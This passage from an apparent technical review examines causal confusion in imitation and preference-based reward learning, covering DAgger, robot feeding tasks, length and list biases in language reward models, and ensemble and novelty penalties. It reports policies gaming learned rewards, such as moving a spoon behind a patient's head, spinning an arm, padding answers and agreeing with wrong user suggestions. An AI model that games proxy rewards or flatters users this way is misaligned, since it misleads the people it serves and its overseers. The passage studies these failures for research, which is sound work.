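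The method depends on inputs that separate the causes from everything else. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Expert queries were also ineffective on the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues attribute to the difference between agreeing with the expert and scoring points. Trial episodes worked better, but they require each episode's true total reward, which developers usually don't have when they optimize a proxy because the goal is hard to measure.

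### Hidden causes or rare examples?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that these failures are not causal. De Haan and colleagues had described the previous state and action as a confounder, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner can observe both. When nothing relevant is hidden, P(action | do(state)) equals P(action | state), and behavioral cloning finds the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a sufficiently flexible model.

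For example, if the invented driver changes pedals once every 50 frames, about 1 percent of frames show the start of braking, with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light still off. With enough of these frames, a flexible policy would learn to brake for pedestrians whether or not the brake light is on. In the effort world, by contrast, the estimate stayed wrong even with a million answers because the data did not record effort.

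Spencer and colleagues argue that the real cause is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. The learner's own errors cause the shift. One wrong action leads to a situation the expert rarely faced, where the next error is more likely. If a policy errs at a rate ε in each of T steps and a single error can make every later step bad, the number of bad steps can grow as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, that is up to 10 bad steps.

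The classic remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached, and the developer adds these labels to the training data and trains it again. The learner sees how to recover from its own errors, and the bound falls to Tε, or 0.1 bad steps in the same example, as long as the expert can recover from a single error with little added loss. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents DAgger as the extension of behavioral cloning that addresses covariate shift. But DAgger can require a lot of the expert's time. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match their own method, which used far fewer.

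Spencer and colleagues believe that many practical problems do not require an expert whom the learner can query during training. If the expert occasionally visits every situation that the learner will reach, the existing demonstrations and a good simulator are enough to correct for the shift, so that error again grows only in proportion to T. They also found that plain behavioral cloning did very well on the usual benchmarks, which are therefore too easy to settle the dispute. But they accept that a truly hidden confounder would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

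*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies that case. In its simplest example, one of five slot-machine arms is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner isn't told, but after each pull it receives a plus or a minus marking the arm as correct or incorrect, and this feedback is sometimes wrong. In principle, the learner can find the correct arm by trying them all.

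Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90 percent of the time and each of the other four 2.5 percent of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20 percent of the time. The learner begins by pulling an arm at random and gets a minus. If it was trained on recordings of the expert, every pull in its data was made by someone who knew the answer, so it treats its own random pull as evidence that the arm is correct. By Bayes' rule, the pulled arm has weight 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 and each of the other four has weight 0.025 · 0.8 = 0.02, so the learner gives the pulled arm a probability of 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent, of being correct. If the learner instead treats the pull as an intervention, which carries no information about the correct arm, only the feedback counts, and the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 4 · 0.8) = 0.2/3.4, or 6 percent.

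| Pulls of the same arm, all with a minus | Probability that it is correct, if the pulls count as the expert's | Probability if they count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 6% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% |

Each minus makes the learner in the middle column more certain that the arm is correct. A held-out test would not reveal the mistake, because the middle column's calculation is right for recordings of the expert. It is wrong only when the learner's own pulls replace the expert's. Ashton suspected a similar mix-up in DQN's stored experience.

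In simulations with five arms, Swamy and colleagues found that such a learner can still be pulling its first, random arm after 2,000 steps, so it is right in only one episode out of five. Whether this happens depends strongly on the error rates. If the feedback were wrong only 1 percent of the time, a single minus would lower the arm's probability in the example from 20 to 8 percent, and the learner would usually move on. Learners that treated their own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

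The two diagnoses fit different cases. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the causes were visible, but too few examples separated them from the previous action. With the slot machines, a cause is hidden, and recordings of the expert mislead the learner no matter how many there are. Swamy and colleagues prove that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent the resulting repetition. They therefore doubt that methods that use only recordings, like the one by Wen and colleagues, can have strong guarantees.

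### Asking people what matters

More recent work tries to get the missing causal information from the demonstrator. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games. An extra term in the loss trains the network to be most active in the parts of the image where the player looked. The trained policy plays without eye tracking.

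The researchers repeated the test with the previous action displayed on the screen. In the game Qbert, the average score of plain behavioral cloning fell from 8,646 to 3,597 with the display, while the policy trained with gaze data scored 5,840. Across all 15 games with the display, gaze data raised scores by an average of 27.1 percent over plain cloning, compared with 13.0 percent in the ordinary games. In a driving simulator, the gain was 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and 8.5 percent on new ones, but the researchers trained only one model for each method.

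The method assumes that people do not look at misleading features, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that even experts get distracted. The method can help with a digit in the corner because players ignore that part of the screen. A correlation over time has no location on the screen that players could ignore, and the researchers state that they did not design the method for the copycat problem.

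In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers show the robot more directly what matters in a task. If a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl and fail when the bowl is gone. To prevent this, the teacher attaches a marker to the cup and says "pick up the cup", and the robot uses both to filter its camera images. In the user study, people needed less total time to teach a task this way, and the robots performed better in new situations. Both methods get the causal information from a person who already has it, so neither helps when the teacher is wrong about what matters.

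### Rewards learned from comparisons

A cloned policy copies actions, whereas a reward model scores them and an optimizer then searches for whatever scores highest. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of causal confusion in learning rewards from preferences. Their three main tasks used simulated robots: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers knew each task's true reward and used it to label the preference comparisons and grade the final policy, but hid it from the learner.

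They took an expert policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs of varying quality. Comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 labeled pairs. They fitted a neural network to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each run as the sum of its step scores, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

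| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward of the two policies, in the same order | 45.0 and 3.4 | 277.2 and 124.0 | 16.6 and 10.3 |
| True reward of the two policies, in the same order | −42.7 and −5.6 | −27.4 and 128.9 | −47.2 and 248.4 |

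The fourth row shows that the bad policy got a higher learned reward than the good one in every task. The optimizer had found what the reward model scores highly, so poor optimization does not explain the failure.

A larger test of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Accuracy on Reacher was 96.6 percent, with a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points if the 1,770 pairs were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share 60 runs, but even a perfect measurement would describe only the audit distribution, the fixed set of examples used to test a reward model. The test contained no examples from the policy-induced distribution, which the optimized policy produces.

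### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, part of the true reward depends on how close the spoon is to the patient's mouth. Almost all the recorded runs approach the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's position in centimeters, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of it and positive values behind it. As long as the spoon stays in front, minus the distance to the mouth is the same number as y:

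| Spoon position y | Minus the distance to the mouth | Learned score, if it equals y |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 | −20 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 10 |

Comparisons between runs in which the spoon stays in front of the face cannot distinguish the two formulas. Tien and colleagues found that the network had learned something close to the signed version, whose score keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth. The network correctly ranked feeding above spilling the food, but it ranked moving the spoon behind the patient's head above both. The reward model for itch scratching had a similar error with signed distances.

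In Reacher, the mistake involved distractors, inputs that play no part in the true reward. One of them, the speed of the arm's joints, had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. The weight hardly mattered in the recorded runs, but a policy can make the arm spin so fast that, even with a small weight, speed outweighs everything else in the learned reward. The trained robot folded its arm and spun. Performance rose almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the main mistake concerned the distance to the mouth, which does matter for the true reward.

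### How much of this was causal?

Both mistakes led the policy outside the support of the training data. The recorded runs contained no spinning at such speeds and few if any spoons behind the head. Tien and colleagues estimated the gap between the training data and the optimized policies' behavior by training a classifier to tell them apart. In itch scratching, the gap was about twice as large when the reward model had to infer whether the robot had scratched as when it received that fact as an input. These failures are therefore partly extremal in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The proxy rests on the wrong feature or the wrong formula, but the damage occurs where data are scarce, and a penalty for leaving the support could in principle detect that.

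More data also helped in some cases, unlike in the effort world. In feeding, the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. In a simpler running task, the learned reward roughly matched the true one at the two larger sizes. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 0.962 to 0.966 and the success rate from 0.053 to 0.100 between 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, but the true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7. The success rate in itch scratching stayed close to zero throughout.

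A reward model that fits the training data better can fit worse elsewhere. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward model by their distance from the true reward, where 0 means agreement. The larger model was closer on the training distribution (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states the policy visited during optimization (0.707 against 0.598).

The closest case to the effort world was a version of the feeding task in which the reward model could not observe the food. The success rate was 0.040, compared with 0.973 when it could. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited observations succeeded 99 percent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information caused the failure through the reward model. The policy trained on the learned reward also moved much further from the training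 data than it did with full observation, so a hidden cause was not the only problem.

Tien and colleagues tried two repairs. First, they penalized the policy for moving away from the training data, using a fixed, pretrained classifier. The results got worse, apparently because the policy could now exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's. They also alternated between training the policy and collecting new comparisons that included its latest runs, for 50 rounds of ten runs each. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. A few hundred of the policy's own runs were not enough to fix it, though the experiment was preliminary and does not show that fresh comparisons never help.

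### Still water

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks that make the causal problem easier to see. In three of them, an agent has to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. In recorded runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water is a reliable sign of success. A reward model can learn to reward the still water, and an agent that optimizes this reward can earn it by stopping anywhere.

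The training and test environments are identical in these tasks, and the optimizer doesn't need extreme speeds. Still water and most grid positions are each common in the recordings, but still water at a position away from the goal is rare. Chen and colleagues included a version with randomly appearing obstacles, partly because an obstacle can stop the agent away from the goal during data collection and so add examples of this combination.

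The reward model learned the goal in some training runs and the water in others. In a task where the agent also has to avoid lava, standard training gave an average return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83 because only some runs learned the right goal. Chen and colleagues' method keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights and asks people to rank the recorded runs that would most reduce its uncertainty. It averaged 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97. They describe the statistical evidence for an improvement across their tasks as not particularly strong, and every method did poorly in one task, where the agent has to find the right door.

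## Why do reward models agree in favoring long and list-shaped answers?

In the still-water tasks, some training runs learned to reward the goal and others learned to reward the water. An ensemble of those models would give conflicting scores to an agent that stops in the wrong place, so a penalty for disagreement would lower the agent's score. But reward models for language often make the same mistake in every run. Many overrate long answers, lists or agreement with the user. When all members of an ensemble overrate the same answer, the penalty stays small.

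### How much of the reward comes from length

Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the increase to the reward models, using three comparison datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum determined which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model followed instructions to write better and worse replies.

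To separate the effect of length from everything else, they grouped answers by length in steps of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Within each group, they compared rewards before and after reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
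| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The share of the gain that remains among answers of similar length is higher for Stack, probably because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting policy in 56, 59 and 64 percent of simulated comparisons on the three collections, against 58, 58 and 63 percent with learned rewards. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favor length themselves. But on WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48 percent, although those answers were longer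 (141 tokens) than the ones from the policy trained on length (118). The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more. In terms of the effort world, training on length may have raised effort as well as length.

The last two rows of the table, a slight preference of 56 percent and a strong correlation of 0.72, can both hold because the correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how many points each extra word earns. If length were the only feature a reward model had learned, the correlation could be 1 even if the model gave length a tiny and correct weight.

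The WebGPT model does seem to have learned mostly to favor longer answers. When the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation dropped to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On RLCD, however, the same balancing left a correlation of 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels cannot fully explain the correlation there. The researchers also found that the score difference stayed near zero for most pairs during training. Where the model was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, even in the pairs it got wrong.

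### Length bias in newer models

Newer reward models don't all favor length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a widely used ranking. The researchers took correct solutions to school math problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model stretch them to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each reward model preferred each version to an incorrect solution of ordinary length. The oldest of the five could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths, but it usually preferred the correct solution when it was stretched. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected the training data to counter length bias and had apparently overcorrected. Among 64 answers to the same prompt,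 the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, far below the values that Singhal and colleagues found on other data.

Other recent tests still find a strong reliance on style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter, less formatted answer. The models agreed with these people only 32.8 percent of the time on average, with individual results from 20.3 to 50.7 percent. The test is deliberately hard. A model that has correctly learned that people usually prefer longer answers will also fail on these exceptions. The low score therefore shows that the models rely on style, but not that they give it too much weight. When a policy was trained against the lowest-scoring of the five, its answers grew from 274 to 331 words, while their quality, as rated by another language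 model, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

### Three explanations for length bias

Raters may simply prefer longer answers. If so, the reward model represents their preference correctly, and developers who want short answers have to ask raters a different question. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7 percent of the time, its reward under the Bradley–Terry formula is only 0.23 points higher, but best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer, will choose it over the shorter one every time.

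Length may also accompany quality without causing it, as in the effort world. The developer then needs comparisons in which someone has changed only the length of an answer.

The reward model may instead extrapolate, the extremal failure that Gao and colleagues described for length. If it learned from short answers to add a fixed amount to the score for each word, it will also prefer 1,000 words to 500. The remedy in this case is to collect comparisons at the lengths the policy reaches, or to keep the policy close to the data.

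All three produce a correlation between length and reward, so measuring that correlation more precisely does not distinguish them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore changed the answers. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions because comparing with the original would mix the feature's effect with other effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature.

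Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices averaged −0.12, while the correlation with a strong reward model's choices averaged +0.36. People's taste therefore cannot explain the models' choices in general, although it may explain them for individual features. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1 percent of the length pairs. This is only an approximate test of length, because the wordier version of the paper's example, an answer about exercise, also adds details such as "at least 30 minutes daily". The experiment is better at ruling out taste than at separating the other two explanations, because an exaggerated answer may lie outside the range of the training data.

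### Lists and agreement with the user

In the same experiment, however, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The models preferred the list in 89.5 percent of the pairs and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent, the lowest rate for any of the five features. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two answers had structure. Human taste therefore explains much of the bias toward lists, though the policy may still use them where prose would be better.

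A preference for formatting can also come from a few bad labels. Reward models may react to bold type, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures by counting characters. For *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers added false labels favoring bold type to 0.7 percent of the training pairs and false labels favoring lists to 1.4 percent. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent. The two answers in each added bold pair had identical text, so only the formatting could explain the label. The rest of the data apparently did little to contradict it.

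To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The five models sided with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases when the suggestion was wrong and in 60 to 99.6 percent when it was right. If users who suggest an answer are usually right, agreement accompanies correctness in the training data much as length accompanies effort. The researchers could not reduce harmful agreement with a simple change to the model's internal representation without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

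Taste may contribute too. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41 percent of the individual pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

These features also correlate with one another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but also more overconfident.

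### Twenty-five reward models per task

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. To find out how different those mistakes are, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

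On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of 64 new summaries. Two models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary for 26 percent of the posts, while two from the same run did so for 43 percent.

Each ensemble had five members, either from five pretraining runs or from a single one. Before combining their scores, the researchers had to make them comparable. The Bradley–Terry fit lets each member add its own constant for each prompt, and these constants would look like disagreement. A small extra term in the training loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores toward zero, prevents this. The researchers then tried several ways of combining the scores, including the plain mean, the lowest score and

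pessimistic score = mean − standard deviation

The five scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3 from the earlier example have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so this rule gives 4.76.

With the largest reward models and the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the ensembles achieved these win rates:

| | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
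| One pretraining seed, five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Average single model | 85.3% | – | – |

The win rate is the share of posts for which a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy. Here the whole gain came from averaging, and subtracting the standard deviation did not increase it. With the smallest reward models, however, the subtraction raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1 to 73.1 percent.

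Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. With the smallest reward models, the researchers lowered the KL penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01, which let the policy move further from its starting point. The larger model's average score for the summaries then fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The ensemble reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who had tested them with synthetic labels.

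### Mistakes that the members share

In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8 percent of the answers in the comparisons, but roughly 50 percent after reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble. The share was similar for policies trained against three of the five members individually. In the Reddit task, the length of the summaries and the longest match between summary and post both doubled. In the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members showed this effect, perhaps because a summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict the article.

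The researchers used the plain mean in these runs, so they did not directly test the penalty for disagreement. But a penalty can only help if the members disagree about the answers in question. Suppose five members score a padded answer 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.2, and a better one 0.9, 1.4, 0.6, 1.3 and 0.8. The means are 1.2 and 1.0. Subtracting the standard deviation gives 1.13 and 0.66, which increases the padded answer's lead from 0.2 to 0.47.

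Lists appeared in about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers. Because the labels showed no visible correlation between lists and quality, the reward models' agreement in favoring lists is a case of shared extrapolation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

Even a small shared error in favor of lists can make a policy write many more of them. As Lamparth and colleagues note, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If lists score δ higher, their odds are therefore multiplied by e^(δ/β). Going from 8 to 50 percent lists multiplies the odds by 11.5. If the starting policy wrote lists 8 percent of the time and training reached the optimum, this takes a lead of only 0.05 · log 11.5 = 0.12 points at β = 0.05,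 the value in this run. A lead of that size corresponds to preferring the list 53 percent of the time. If raters had this preference, lists would make up about 8.4 percent of the preferred answers and 7.6 percent of the rejected ones, so the rounded counts do not quite rule it out.

The causal account fits length better. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so length did correlate with preference in the labels, and longer summaries usually cover more of the post. The policy could earn reward by adding words, whether or not they covered anything important. Extrapolation probably made this worse, since the final summaries were much longer than those in the comparisons.

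### Why different seeds make the same mistake

All the reward models in an ensemble learn from the same labels. Even if five teams in the effort world each collected their own 10,000 answers and fit a line, their predictions for L = 2 would all be close to 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The mean minus the standard deviation would be about 1.57, although the true value is −0.4. The spread among the teams measures the same estimation error as an ordinary standard error, and training with a new seed adds no information about what happens when someone sets the length.

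The members also share a training objective, which gives weight to any feature that predicts the labels. Length is easy to detect, and the confident predictions Singhal and colleagues observed suggest that a reward model can learn it while learning little from most pairs. Finally, the pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew text from the same collection, so the models' internal representations probably have much in common. Changing the pretraining seed made the ensembles more diverse but didn't remove these shared factors.

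### What another member can add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can gain when its members' errors correlate. Suppose that each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. Averaging over J members shrinks the variance of u by a factor of J but leaves c unchanged. If each error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

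variance of the mean error = σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)/J · ρ)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, half of each member's error variance is shared:

| Members | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

However many members the developer adds, the ensemble never does better than two independent ones. In general, the limit is 1/ρ.

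An optimizer also searches for answers with large errors. For best-of-K sampling, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most √(2v · log K), where v is the variance of the mean error. The proof assumes that errors average zero for each prompt and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With 64 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 2.88 points for one member, 2.23 for five and 2.08 for 25. Increasing the number of candidates to 4,096 raises the bound for 25 members to 2.94, which more than cancels the benefit of the larger ensemble. The actual overestimate can be smaller. The bound may also fail for a policy that reinforcement learning has moved to new kinds of answers, where the errors may no longer average zero.

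Disagreement among the members depends only on u, the part of their errors that they don't share. The expected size of the disagreement is σ² · (J − 1)/J · (1 − ρ), which falls to zero as the errors become identical. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared part cannot be recovered from the scores alone. If every long answer were one point better than assumed, and every member's error on it one point lower, all the scores would stay the same. Likewise, we cannot tell the effort world from the length world by looking only at the scores.

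Measuring the shared error therefore requires information about quality from outside the ensemble. Researchers often use a stronger judge and subtract its score from every member's score. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the members' errors, they look like an additional error that all members share. If the judge makes the same mistake as the members, the subtraction hides it. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this hidden error. They measured less reward hacking with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles than with a language model that was not trained on those comparisons.

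## When does a confidence bound catch a causal mistake anyway?

An ensemble gives no warning of a mistake that all its members share, but a defender of pessimism can argue that many causal mistakes do raise the measured uncertainty. An optimizer that exploits a misleading feature tends to push it to extremes, where training examples are scarce and the models' scores become erratic. The models may also explain the same data in different ways, and then they give different scores to an answer that fits only one explanation. Experiments support both arguments, but under conditions that the effort world only partly meets.

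### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated agent that earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The policy that collected the training data rarely left that room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward outside it, and single reward networks gave some positions there very high scores. When the researchers computed new policies from these rewards, some did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks instead, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The false high scores varied from network to network, so averaging lowered them even without a penalty for disagreement.

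A single reward model has no other members to disagree with, but its developer can still measure how unfamiliar an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N sampling in three steps:

1. Have the language model answer a set of training questions, which gives a collection of typical answers.
2. Run these answers through the reward model and record the features that its first ten layers compute. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce them.
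3. For each new answer, compare the predictor's output P with the reward model's actual features T, and subtract the squared error from the reward:

pessimistic score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The predictor reproduces the features of typical answers well but those of unusual answers badly, so its error measures how novel an answer is. The technique is called "caution" because it is the reverse of curiosity, which rewards exploring agents for reaching situations they cannot yet predict.

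In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) scored them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They also tested it on the harder math of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard.

| Accuracy with 512 answers per question | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
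|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

When choosing from fewer answers, the reward model alone reached 79.3 percent on GSM8K and 17.3 percent on BigBench-Hard. Its choices got worse when it had more answers to choose from, and the penalty prevented much of that decline without anyone having to identify the misleading features.

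Most of the improvement came from the penalty, as the last row shows. Using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most predictable answer and ignoring the reward, did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and twice as well on BigBench-Hard, where adding the reward hurt performance. Even on GSM8K, the best combination gave the penalty four times the weight of the reward.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about laundry. The answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and did not mark its final number in the required format. The penalty lowered it to 996th. For another question, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. The researchers note that most answers to easy problems contain the correct number, but some ignore the format, and the penalty filters out those that do. Part of the gain on GSM8K may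 therefore come from formatting.

### Why a familiar mistake passes

The predictor learns which answers are typical, and its training uses no information about which are good. Suppose half of the language model's ordinary answers end with a cheerful summary, and the reward model overrates such summaries. The predictor will have trained on many of them, so its error on them will be small and the penalty will leave their advantage intact.

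Yu and colleagues' proof that caution beats plain best-of-N does not cover this case. The proof uses a simplified setting where answers are points in a feature space and the learned and true rewards are both linear. It assumes that the two rewards agree along a few familiar directions and differ only along the others. Every mistake then involves an unfamiliar direction, so a good novelty score finds all of them. The effort world breaks this assumption because its fitted slope of 0.8 is wrong at ordinary lengths too.

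We can add a novelty penalty to that example. Length has variance 2, so L²/2 is the squared distance from ordinary length, measured in standard deviations. An optimizer that maximizes 0.8L − λ · L²/2 will choose L = 0.8/λ:

| λ | Chosen length | True value in the effort world | True value in the length world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

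The penalty is useful because without it the optimizer would lengthen answers without limit, and the loss in the effort world would keep growing. But at every λ the optimizer still lengthens answers, when in the effort world it should shorten them. Because the penalty depends only on length, it also shrinks the gain in the length world by the same factor as the loss in the effort world.

A novelty score that covers several features at once can do better, since an intervention may combine ordinary features in an unusual way, such as still water away from the goal in the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues. This would help less in the effort world. Even if the score took each writer's effort into account, about 14 percent of the recorded answers would have a combination of length and effort at least as unusual as that of an average-effort answer padded by 2 units.

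The quality of a novelty score also depends on choices unrelated to causes. A larger predictor had about half the error of a lightweight one on the reward model's features, but it led to lower final accuracy on GSM8K, 80.2 percent compared with 82.2 percent. The larger predictor reproduced the features of unusual answers too, which made them look familiar. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, final accuracy was at most 74.9 percent.

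Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning can also train a policy to exploit errors in the penalty. This apparently happened when Tien and colleagues penalized their robots for leaving the training data.

### Uncertainty learned from the labels

A reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) represents each answer's reward as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It predicts a comparison by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both answers' distributions. Training on ordinary comparisons tends to lower σ where the model predicts people's choices correctly and raise it where it doesn't.

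Sun and colleagues define an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of other answers. For two answers with the same σ, the overlap is

e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²))

The overlap equals 1 when the means are equal. With σ = 1, it is 0.61 when they are 2 points apart. During reinforcement learning, λ times the average overlap is subtracted from the mean reward.

The estimate was higher on math, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat, while an ordinary five-member ensemble gave similar values for all of them. The policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then fell with a standard reward model, but it rose for longer and reached a higher maximum with PURM.

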